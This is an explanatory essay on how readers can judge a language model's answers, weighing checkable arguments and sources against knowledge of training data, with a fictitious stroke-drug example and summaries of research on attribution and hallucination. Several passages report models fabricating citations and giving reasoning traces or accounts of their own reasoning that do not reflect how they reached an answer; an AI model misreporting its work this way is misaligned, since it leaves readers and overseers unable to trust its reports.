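# Trusting a language model's answers: checkable arguments and sources, or knowledge of how it was trained

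## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a written request. People ask these programs about medicine, law, history, mathematics and much else, and wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones. A reader who does not already know the subject has to decide whether to believe the answer.

A reader deciding whether to trust a language model's answer can consider roughly three things. The first is the argument and sources that may come with the answer, which the reader can check. The second is the model's *training history*, which covers what text it learned from, where that text came from, and how later training shaped the result. The third is its *track record*, or how often it has been right on similar questions in the past. People disagree about how much each of these is worth. Some would judge only the argument. Some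 argue that the origin of the training data cannot settle whether an answer is true, while others still count how a model was made as evidence. Others would go by tested performance.

### How a model comes to answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building a model. Developers first collect an enormous number of documents, largely from the internet, and filter them. In *pre-training*, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model. A language model's task is to predict the next word, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's *weights* to improve its predictions. The weights are the numbers that determine how strongly the model's internal units affect one another.

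*Post-training* follows. In one common method, people judge the model's outputs and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer. In another, which suits mathematics and computer code, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The two methods can reward different answers, since people sometimes prefer a wrong answer that reads well. Developers then build the model into a product, which may include web search. Many recent models also generate intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before the answer. The reader may not see the trace, and its steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

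Nothing in ordinary pre-training ties a fact to the document it came from. Every document adjusts the same set of weights, and the finished model keeps only those weights. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) describe models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they have learned, and blame this on standard practice, which neglects attribution. A model without search can still produce a reference on request, but generates it the same way as the rest of its text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cite Pretrain* that a model can answer a question correctly and still make up the citation.

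Developers could train a model to cite the documents it learned from. Khalifa and colleagues attached identifiers to 100,000 artificial documents about fictitious people, trained a model on them, and taught it to give the right identifier with each answer, with reasonable success. Huang and colleagues tried the idea on Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers. Adding a title to each document did little for facts that the model had to paraphrase or piece together. Adding practice questions that went from source to fact and from fact to source raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points. These models were small, though, and the method needs extra training that developers don't normally do.

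Web search gives the reader something firmer to check, because the system can link to real pages. But Khalifa and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the model relied on the pages it fetched. A linked page may support an answer well even if the answer came from somewhere else.

### An invented example

Suppose a reader asks a model about a drug for preventing strokes. (The drug, the trial and the figures are fictitious.) The model replies that the drug cuts the risk of stroke by 30% and cites a clinical trial. It adds that, among people with a 4% risk over the length of the trial, doctors would have to treat about 83 to prevent one stroke. A 30% cut takes the risk from 4% to 2.8%, a difference of 1.2 percentage points, or 0.012, and 1 / 0.012 is about 83.

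Doctors call that last figure the *number needed to treat*. For a preventive measure, it is one divided by the result of subtracting the risk in the treated group from the risk in the untreated group, according to HealthKnowledge's *Numbers needed to treat (NNTs)*, a page from a public health textbook. Cook (1995), in *The number needed to treat*, called it more meaningful for clinical decisions than relative measures such as the 30%. The relative cut is 30% whether the baseline risk is 1% or 10%, but preventing one stroke means treating about 333 people in the first case and about 33 in the second. The number needed to treat also depends on how long the trial followed its patients. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, teaches that both baseline risk and length of follow-up limit the measure.

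The working is a small *derivation*, a series of stated steps from premises to a conclusion, each of which can be checked. An *agreed premise* is a starting claim that the reader already accepts or can check without the model. The formula is an agreed premise, and so is the 4% if the reader can find it in health statistics or get it from a doctor. The 30% becomes one only when the reader has looked up the trial, preferably in the *primary source*, the document that first records a finding, text or event. Here that is the investigators' own report rather than a newspaper story or a textbook chapter about it.

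The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as *valid* if its premises could not be true while its conclusion was false, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. It gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: every toaster is made of gold, everything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. The stroke arithmetic is also valid, since 83 follows from 4% and 30%. If the drug really cuts the risk by 15%, the argument is still valid but unsound, and the right number is about 167.

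One step in the answer is not deductive. A trial that found a 30% reduction in risk can make it likely that the drug reduces risk by 30% in other people, but it does not logically guarantee this, because a trial follows a limited group for a limited time and chance affects the result. Strict validity applies only to the reasoning that follows once the reader has accepted the general claim.

A *necessary condition* for something is one without which it cannot hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are necessary for human life. A *sufficient condition* is one that guarantees it. Soundness is sufficient for a true conclusion but not necessary, since people often reach true conclusions by bad arguments. A reader who finds a flaw in the model's derivation has therefore lost a reason to believe the conclusion,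 but the conclusion may still be true.

A reader who accepts the model's 30% without checking it is relying on *testimony*, a claim believed because someone says so. People learn most of what they know about history or science this way. Philosophers disagree about what entitles the hearer to believe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists allow the hearer to believe the speaker unless there is some reason for doubt.

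The word "testimony" fits a program a little awkwardly, because testimony normally involves somebody who means to inform. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey defines a second sense, the hearer's, which requires only that the hearer reasonably take an act of communication as conveying the information. Whether a program performs acts of communication is open to dispute, but readers plainly treat its answers as if it did.

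### Two things called provenance

*Provenance* means origin. In discussions of language models, the word can refer to the origin of the training data (which documents were used, where they came from and who collected them) or the origin of a particular claim, such as the trial behind the 30%. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) suggests recording both kinds, with credentials for AI agents that would list the model's main training data, and signed records of who made a given piece of content.

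*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes a closely related distinction. A *corroborative* attribution identifies a source that supports the output, whether or not the model was trained on it, while a *contributive* attribution identifies training text that influenced the output. The stroke trial's report would corroborate the 30% even if the developer never had a copy. The training text that led the model to answer "30%" might be a forum post repeating an advertisement.

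The training text that shapes a model's answer is often not text that supports it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a search of more than 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the training passages that most influenced a model's factual answers. The paper's method was the best at finding influential passages, but a classical text search was better at finding passages that state the fact. The two kinds of passages matched more closely as models grew and trained on more data.

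Outsiders cannot search the training data of most leading models, because developers disclose so little about it. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are an exception. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool, *OLMoTrace*, that compares an answer with all of its model's training data, in one case 3.2 billion documents, and finds word-for-word matches in about four and a half seconds. They warn users not to read a match as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it.

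In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) made the problem easier by planting known sources in the training data. They further trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles, asked questions about the contents, and tried to identify which article each response came from. Their best method placed a correct document in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the strongest ordinary search method, averaged over plain and deliberately disguised questions. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes a model built to expose traces of its training examples as it makes each prediction, though linking those traces to individual readable sources is still a goal.

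The reader with the stroke answer may need only minutes to look up a published trial, but nearly all readers, and often researchers too, are unable to find the training text behind the "30%".

### Truth, justification and trust

People confuse three issues with a model's answer: whether it is true, whether a given reader is justified in believing it, and whether the model deserves trust on the next question.

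The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a pair of cases from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable, so she believes him when he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he is making it up, for the first time, and Barney happens to have been there. The claim is true in both versions, and Wilma has the same grounds for believing it, though philosophers dispute whether those grounds are enough to justify her belief when Fred is inventing. Fred also has the same excellent record in both, which did not stop him from fabricating in the second.

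A model can cite a nonexistent trial to support a true claim about a reduction in strokes. A reader who has looked up a real trial can have good reason to believe a figure that later research overturns. One correct answer about strokes is weak evidence that the model will answer a question about tax law correctly.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, focus on whether the reader has adequate grounds for accepting an answer. Two people may accept the same correct answer, one after examining the evidence and the other because the interface encouraged it. A study that only measures whether users accept correct answers and reject wrong ones will score them alike. The paper adds that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise its limits in a particular case. Marchal and colleagues are more concerned with what would make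 a model trustworthy in general. They want the model to show demonstrated competence, reasoning that others can inspect and refute, and honest conduct, including admitting the limits of its knowledge.

### What each check would catch in the stroke answer

A reader can check the arithmetic with a calculator, without trusting the model. This would catch an answer that mistook the 30% relative reduction for a drop of 30 percentage points and divided 1 by 0.30, giving about 3 people instead of the correct 83. It would not reveal whether the 30% figure itself was false.

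To check the 30% figure, the reader has to open the trial report. The trial may not exist, or its investigators may have found 15%. The 30% may also cover strokes and heart attacks together, or come from patients who had already had one stroke, whose risk may be well above 4%. In each of these cases, the conclusion is unsupported even though the division is correct.

Suppose that the arithmetic is right and the report gives exactly 30%, for strokes alone, in patients like these, but that the model's answer omits a second, equally large and careful trial that found no reduction. Every step the reader can see is correct. If the two trials deserve equal weight, their average reduction is 15%, and doctors would have to treat about 167 people to prevent one stroke, twice as many as the model's answer implies. The reader would discover this only by searching beyond the answer, for instance in a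 register of clinical trials or a review that gathers every trial of the drug. The training history might prompt that search if it showed that the developer had collected the model's text before the second trial came out, and a track record might do so if testers had caught the model leaving out unfavourable results before, but the reader still wouldn't know from either which trial was missing.

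## First position: judge the argument, not its author

People who hold the first position want readers to judge a language model's answers as they would an anonymous letter. If the stroke answer had arrived in such a letter, a reader could still check the division, look up the trial and see whether its patients resembled the people in question. If all of that held up, the reader would have good reason to believe that doctors must treat about 83 people to prevent one stroke, and learning who wrote the letter would add little.

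### Why an argument can replace its author

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 blog post on rationality, makes the case with two pairs of speakers. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur, who is listening, thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie then each make a surprising claim about physics. David explains his in detail, with references, while Ernie's argument needs several leaps of faith, and both insist that they can't give a better argument. Arthur again gives David's claim 90% and Ernie's 10%.

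Arthur then asks for the information he lacked in each case. He learns that Barry and Charles have equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, and that David and Ernie have the same credentials. He now finds Barry only slightly more credible than Charles, but he still finds David more credible than Ernie, by as much as before. Credentials add little once Arthur knows the arguments, but the arguments matter to him just as much after he learns the credentials.

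Yudkowsky uses a garden sprinkler to show how ordinary probability theory can account for this. The sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time, and the pavement is slippery from one minute after it starts until just after it stops, so the chance of a slippery pavement while the sprinkler is on is 90%. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 10% of 90%, or 9%. Someone who knows that it is night and that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, without averaging in the 9%. Night matters only because it makes a running sprinkler more likely, so it adds nothing once the person knows the sprinkler is running.

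One fact *screens off* another when, for anyone who knows the first, the second adds nothing further to the probability of a claim. Yudkowsky draws the relationships as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Night leads to the sprinkler, which leads to the slippery pavement. For expertise, the arrows run from truth to argument to expert belief. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts who meet those arguments tend to believe the claims. An expert's belief is therefore evidence of a good argument somewhere, and through it of truth. A listener who has the argument itself no longer needs the hint:

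P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The upright bar means "given".

Some invented figures illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose half of all claims in a field are true. Good arguments exist for 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, and an expert believes 90% of the claims that have a good argument and 10% of those that don't. If Arthur knows only that the expert believes a claim, he should think it 74% likely to be true. If he has found a good argument for it, he should think it 80% likely, and learning that the expert agrees shouldn't change that. If he has established that no good argument exists, he should think it 20% likely, whatever the expert believes.

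For a language model, training history takes the place of credentials. Knowing that a developer trained a model on medical journals gives a reader more reason to think the "83" has a sound basis. This is useful to a reader who has only the number, but much less useful to one who has worked through the arithmetic and read the trial report.

### How far the result reaches

Yudkowsky says Ernie's credentials stop mattering only under two conditions. Arthur must know enough to follow the argument, since otherwise the technical terms are "just impressive noises". He must also believe that Ernie has given every step and all the support he relied on, including any authorities he listened to.

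Yudkowsky admits that real arguments never quite meet these conditions, so authority never becomes entirely irrelevant. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and judging a single step may require intuitions that come only with thirty years' experience. He would trust a statement about probability slightly more if it came from E. T. Jaynes, a leading probability theorist, than if he had made it himself. But when he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, he relied on the algebra rather than Jaynes's authority.

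The admission may weaken the position more than it seems to. In a different set of invented figures, the expert sometimes knows of a problem that the argument leaves out. Among claims with a good argument, the expert now believes 90% of the true ones but only 60% of the false ones. Arthur has seen the argument and is 80% confident that the claim is true. His confidence should rise to 86% if the expert agrees, but fall to 50% if the expert disagrees, which is where it was before he heard the argument. With these numbers, the expert's agreement is nearly redundant, but disagreement still matters. In the stroke example, the omitted second trial is the sort of problem a specialist would know about.

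Deductive proofs don't have this problem. If an argument is valid, no extra fact can make it invalid, so a reader who is certain of the premises can ignore whatever the author left out. But a new trial can weaken an argument from evidence without contradicting anything in it. The case for ignoring the author is therefore much stronger for the division in the stroke answer than for the step from one trial to patients in general.

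The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that full technical arguments, presented to people who can follow them, exist in only a few rare fields. He added that even when people seem to offer such arguments, what they state is often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people tend to defer too much when they can partly evaluate an argument, so they would do better to rely more on argument wherever they can. Another commenter disagreed in 2024, arguing that many people now defer too little. Popular cranks are good debaters, the commenter said, audiences overestimate how well they understand the subject, and a partial check can easily miss the one flaw that ruins an argument.

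Yudkowsky himself gave global warming as an exception. So many observations bear on it, he wrote, that someone who tries to weigh them alone will do even worse than someone who tries to pick the right authority. In a companion post, *Hug the Query*, he accepts that people must judge the speaker when they can't check a calculation, for reasons such as missing background knowledge, lack of time or information that is private. So the position is a preference for getting as close to the evidence as one can, and how close that is will vary a lot between readers.

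*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by a writer who posts as TsviBT, goes further and denies that "text screens off thought" at all. It argues that readers want to know what produced the words, to ask follow-up questions, and to have somebody's reputation depend on the claim. A commenter on the essay suggested comparing a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim in number theory, with a collection of Vietnam veterans' own accounts of human rights abuses. If a language model turned out to have written both, the number would be as valuable as before, but the accounts would be worthless. This seems right, and it limits how far readers can judge an argument without considering its author, because when the only evidence for a claim is that somebody was there, they have no separate argument to judge.

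Yudkowsky's graph also has just one expert in it. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, consider two friends who both predict a thunderstorm. The second prediction may be worth little if they heard the same radio forecast. Graphs like Yudkowsky's can handle a few dependent sources, but the paper argues that in their current form they cannot represent even a small social network, where sources talk to one another. A reader who asks three models the stroke question has a similar difficulty, since the models probably learned from overlapping text and it is hard to tell how much their agreement is worth. This is a point in favour of the first position, because a reader who opens the trial report doesn't have to work that out.

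### Why the premises must be agreed

A valid argument guarantees only that its conclusion is at least as probable as all of its premises being true together. If four premises are each 95% probable, the conclusion is at least 80% probable, because the chance that at least one premise is false is at most 20%. With ten such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to 50%. The conclusion may have other support, but a long derivation can be valid at every step and still leave the reader unsure of its conclusion. If the reader thinks the 30% reduction is only 10% likely to be right, correct arithmetic will not by itself make the 83 any more believable than that.

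The guarantee also means that a doctor who is 95% sure that 83 is wrong cannot consistently think the premises are more than 5% likely to all be true. The doctor may accept every step of the division and conclude that the trial must be mistaken. Logic rules out accepting the premises while rejecting the conclusion, but it doesn't determine whether to reject a premise or accept the conclusion. An argument moves people towards its conclusion only if they are more confident that the premises are true than that the conclusion is false. This is why the first position requires agreed premises as well as a derivation.

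*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) builds the same limit into a formal language for scientific work by AI agents. A program checks whether the declared support for a claim obeys the rules, but the result depends on the evidence that somebody chose to admit. The check does not establish that this evidence is accurate, or that the formal version of a claim means the same as the prose. A match between the reader's premise and the model's does not establish accuracy either. If the reader took the 30% from the same advertisement that shaped the model's answer, their figures will match even if the advertisement is wrong.

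People who start from different premises can sometimes find more basic ones they share. A reader who distrusts the stroke trial because the manufacturer paid for it may accept a trial by someone else. One person can also show that the other's beliefs conflict, which gives the other a reason to change at least one of them without accepting a new premise. Otherwise, they can at least agree that if the drug cuts the risk by 30% and the risk is 4%, the number needed to treat is about 83. Neither has to believe the 30% to accept this. But if they disagree about the 30% itself and there is no evidence about it that both accept, a derivation cannot settle the disagreement, and the reader has to rely on something else, such as how often the source has been right.

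Arguing from the reader's own beliefs is risky when the arguer is a language model. Nearly everyone believes something false, and a valid argument from a false premise can reach a false conclusion. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail any conclusion. A model that searched a reader's beliefs for convenient premises could produce valid arguments for many falsehoods, and the reader would already accept every premise.

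### Where the demand for reasons ends

A sceptic can ask for a reason to accept each premise, then for a reason to accept that reason. The reasons either go on for ever, go round in a circle, or stop at something without an argument behind it. This is the *regress problem*, which goes back to the ancient Greek sceptics. Foundationalists reply that some beliefs, such as those about what one is now seeing, need no argument. Coherentists reply that beliefs can support one another as a network, and infinitists accept an endless supply of reasons. A more modest solution is to rely on agreed premises. Two people who want to settle the stroke question need only trace the reasons back to premises that neither wishes to dispute, though they may both be wrong about them.

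Lewis Carroll found a similar regress in the step from premises to conclusion. In his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, which plainly follows from them. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z and asks for another premise, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and so on without end. The usual reply is that a rule of inference is a way of getting from premises to a conclusion, not another premise, and somebody has to use it. The reader must therefore accept some of the rules that the model's argument uses, as well as some of its premises.

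Bowers and Ludäscher (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, give a practical version of the regress. In their example, a sceptical user keeps demanding better grounds for a model's claim that a large number is prime. The exchange ends with a *proof assistant*, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The user still trusts this program, but many people have examined it closely and it played no part in producing the answer.

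### Answers that arrive with their evidence

Bowers and Ludäscher's framework, TAIR (Trustworthy AI Results), treats a language model as an untrusted generator. The model must supply each answer with an *evidence structure*, which people or programs can use to check the answer. This might be a formal proof in mathematics, or a map of the arguments on each side in law. For a claim like the 30%, it might be a chain of citations with the reasoning explained at each link.

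The framework has four principles. Outside tools or experts must be able to assess an answer without trusting the model. Checking the evidence should be much easier than producing it, just as multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easier than starting with 8,051 and finding those two factors. The user can reject weak evidence and ask for better, so that the question, answer and evidence improve over several rounds. The standard of evidence should suit the subject and the person asking, since a patient and an auditor need different evidence.

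This position rests on a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between the *context of discovery*, or how someone arrives at a result, and the *context of justification*, or how they show it to be right. The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring on other grounds, and the daydream isn't evidence for or against it. Bowers and Ludäscher leave discovery to the model and judge only the justification. They cite research showing that models often misdescribe how they reached an answer, so they ask for evidence that would be good however the model reached its answer.

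TAIR is still a proposal, which its designers planned to build and evaluate on legal questions. Under the plan, language models choose the kind of evidence, write it, and score it before the user sees anything, so the independence of the evidence depends heavily on the final check. Where no mechanical checker exists, the first principle allows experts to judge the evidence instead. A layperson then trusts an expert rather than a model, which may well be better but still means relying on authority.

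These principles have a longer record in conventional software. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a *certifying algorithm* as one that produces a *witness* with each output, an easily checked proof that a bug has not corrupted that output. One of the paper's examples amounts to seating guests at two tables so that no two who have quarrelled sit together. An ordinary program answers only whether this is possible. A certifying program also supplies a seating plan if the answer is yes, or, if it is no, a ring containing an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between tables, so with an odd number the last guest would end up at the same table as the first, with whom they have also quarrelled.

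The host only needs to see why this ring rules out a seating plan, and doesn't need to know how the program found it or that such a ring exists whenever the seating is impossible. McConnell and colleagues insist that the user understand why passing the check proves the answer, so a checking program that is simple to run is not sufficient by itself. When a witness fails, the user rejects the output as untrusted, even though the output may be correct and only the witness faulty.

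The idea is at least as old as al-Khwarizmi's medieval book on algebra, in which McConnell and colleagues find a partial check for multiplication. They know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. An error in the LEDA software library contributed to the idea's modern revival. The library included a test for whether a network can be drawn on a flat surface without any lines crossing. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, the test contained an error that came to light only after years of intensive use. The discovery persuaded two of LEDA's developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, to make certification a design principle. In slides titled *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn notes that a programmer could keep the program secret and publish only the checker. Developers who won't disclose their language models' training data could similarly offer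 a checker, at least for questions that allow a witness.

*Proof-carrying code* applies the idea to programs from strangers. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, describe how the kernel, the core of an operating system, can publish a safety policy and accept outside code that comes with a formal proof of obeying it. The kernel checks the proof and then runs the code. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, stresses that the host needs neither cryptography nor any outside party to do this, so it doesn't have to verify a signature showing who wrote the program. The party that checks the proof also writes the policy, which settles the problem of agreed premises. But the proof covers only what the policy covers, so a program that is safe to run can still give wrong answers about strokes.

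Asking for evidence does not necessarily make a model right more often. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) reports a small comparison on 12 technical questions, mostly about what computer programs can do. AI agents answered each question twice, once by reasoning alone and once through a system that allowed no unchecked step. Both methods got all 12 right. The unaided agents were highly confident every time, so their confidence would not have exposed a mistake. Each answer from the checking system came with evidence that a machine had verified. For someone who prefers to go by tested performance, the unaided agents' perfect score is only weak evidence of reliability, because a method that fails on one question in ten would still get all 12 right about 28% of the time.

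### Falsifiability as one requirement among several

Marchal and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, include a version of this position, which they call *falsifiability*, in their account of trustworthy AI agents. An agent should present its claims in a form that others could prove wrong, with a record of the evidence, the tools it used and how it vetted its sources. It should be able to show how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and state what conditions would invalidate its conclusion. They compare this record to the methods section of a scientific paper. In the stroke example, the model would have to mention that the 83 applies only at a baseline risk of about 4%, and that a second trial found no benefit.

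Unlike Bowers and Ludäscher, they also want the stated reasoning to be a faithful account of how the agent reached its conclusion. A good proof can pass TAIR even if the model found the answer some other way. Faithfulness adds little to a complete mathematical proof, but it matters more when the agent has weighed conflicting trials, because the reader then wants to know what it discounted and why.

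Marchal and colleagues treat falsifiability as a complement to knowledge about the source. They also call for honest conduct, provenance records for both models and content, and demonstrated competence, which would include expert-supervised tests in each field before widespread use. They suggest that if agents come to understand some subjects better than people do, evaluators will have to look less at whether the outputs are accurate and more at whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent.

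## The argument that training data's origin is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth

A related argument is that readers needn't care where a model's training text came from, because good origins are neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. A reader can establish a claim while knowing nothing about the text behind it, and a model trained only on true text can still give false answers. Both points are correct, but they don't show that origins are irrelevant, because something can be good evidence for a conclusion without being necessary or sufficient for it.

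### Establishing a claim without knowing its origin

Chemists accept the benzene ring whatever they think of Kekulé's daydream, and readers can likewise judge a language model's mathematical proof apart from its origin. If a proof assistant accepts the proof, and the formal statement means what the reader takes it to mean, the reader has good grounds to believe the theorem even if the developer keeps the training data secret. Few answers come with formal proofs, but one such case is enough to refute the claim that readers must know the training data's origin to trust an answer.

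The reader doesn't need to know what the training text was, and experiments with small models show that the text didn't even have to be reliable for the model to be right so often.

### Learning truth from unreliable text

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models to predict the next move in online chess games. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, yet it played at a rating of about 1500. The researchers explain this as a kind of majority vote. Weak players blunder often, but in any given position they tend to blunder in different ways, while many of them find the sensible move. A model that learns how often people play each move, and always picks the most common one, avoids most of the individual blunders. When the model chose moves in proportion to how often people played them, it no longer outplayed the players it had learned from. A model trained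 on players rated up to 1500, whose games were less varied, didn't outplay them either.

The same thing can happen with facts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 100 simulated experts on a world of fictional people and places. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on what these experts wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common.

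This works only if the errors are independent. If most of the 80 had copied the same advertisement, the model would have learned its error. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still be more accurate than its sources when people share misconceptions, if those people write mostly about what they know. In simulations where each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, models came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they kept to their own subjects. A model could sometimes also combine facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could. A simple shortcut got 20% of these questions right, while the model got 34%, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate fact.

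Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied what happens when the errors agree with one another. He trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in another they all followed a consistent false rule. He measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

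With random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0%. With the consistent false rule, models of four sizes gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8%, and these figures fell below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. So the models modestly preferred truth to random errors but didn't prefer it to a consistent falsehood. They did somewhat favour the truth over a false rule of a different design, for reasons Krestnikov couldn't identify. When the main false rule was more common than the correct one, the models favoured the false rule. Its solutions won 72% of direct comparisons when it made up 60% of the training examples, and 90% when it made up 80%.

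Krestnikov withdrew some stronger claims from an earlier version of the paper. He had based them on comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. When errors take many forms, each form gets only a little of the probability, so the correct solution wins easily and the comparison is a poor test of whether a model prefers truth. But a reader normally sees only one answer, and a model that picks the likeliest one benefits from the same effect, as the simulated experts showed. Scattered errors in the training text may therefore do the reader little harm, but a widely repeated error may do a lot, as could happen in the stroke example if dozens of forum posts repeated the advertised 30%. The experiments used models with at most about three billion weights, though, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

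A model may also learn to distinguish true from false text in another way. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A model can then predict the next words better if it tracks which sort of text it is in. The researchers' very small model first memorised individual facts and only later developed an internal separation between true and false statements. They also found supporting evidence in full-sized language models. This presumably helps less against an advertisement that is accurate except for the 30% figure.

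### How true text can lead to false answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts each word from only the previous two, a kind that dominated language modeling in the 1980s and 1990s. Suppose the program has read two unobjectionable sentences equally often: "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". When it chooses between "her" and "his", it can use only the words "out of", so it will be wrong at least half the time.

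Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, measured the effect with a similarly simple model. They trained it on 10,000 true film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The model generated new records by choosing each entry based on the one before, so it could attach a real director to the wrong film. Almost none of its records were false when nearly every fact appeared repeatedly in the training data, but about half were false when every fact appeared just once. In some experiments, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut the rate of false output by up to 40%, even though the facts and their source stayed the same.

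Modern models take in far more context, so they can avoid mistakes like these. Kalai and colleagues give a more general argument that doesn't depend on how a model predicts words.

They first assume that the training text contains no errors. A model could then avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting passages it had read. But pre-training rewards a model for matching the probabilities of text in general, including text it has not seen, and these models would do that badly.

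The next step connects producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements of the sort found in the training text, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. One simply counts a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

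generation error ≥ 2 × test error − V/E − δ

Generation error is the share of the model's own output that is false, and test error is the share of test items it misjudges. V is the number of possible valid statements, and E is the number of possible errors. δ is the difference between how often the model's output falls above the threshold and how often real text does. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is large, just scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down could improve its predictions.

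Birthdays show why the test error can't always be small. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so if the training text never mentions it, the model can only guess which date is valid. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so V/E is tiny. If δ is small too, a model that does badly on the test must generate many false birthdays.

To estimate how many birthdays a model will get wrong, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the next sighting has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections, which with a billion training examples lower the 20% to about 19%, before subtracting δ. The model gives a date rather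 than admitting ignorance because text about birthdays usually contains a date.

The theorem covers only models that have not yet had post-training, and Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are not inevitable. A system could avoid them by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database, using a calculator for sums, and answering "I don't know" to everything else. They think errors persist after post-training partly because common tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They also expect error rates to be higher when the training text contains mistakes, as real text does, and cite evidence that models repeat those mistakes.

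Experiments have found that consistent or accurate text can cause errors in other ways. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on consistent biographies of invented people. As soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they became overconfident about people who were not in their training data.

Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it learned earlier. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, gave models further training on 8,000 Wikipedia facts they had already learned and 8,000 they hadn't. In a representative model, accuracy on a separate set of previously learned facts fell from 93% to 78%. Training only on previously learned facts caused no such drop. A method that kept the model's outputs close to its earlier ones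 reduced the drop to about two percentage points.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared training on accurate text with training on less accurate text. The researchers trained a model to write biographies, then checked its claims about other people against Wikipedia. When they trained it on Wikipedia itself, 54.9% of its claims were correct. This rose to 76.6% when they instead used biographies the model had written, after removing any claims that a classifier marked as false based on the model's internal state. Both versions gave answers of about the same length. Reliable text still contributed to this result, because the researchers used Wikipedia articles about 250 people to train the classifier.

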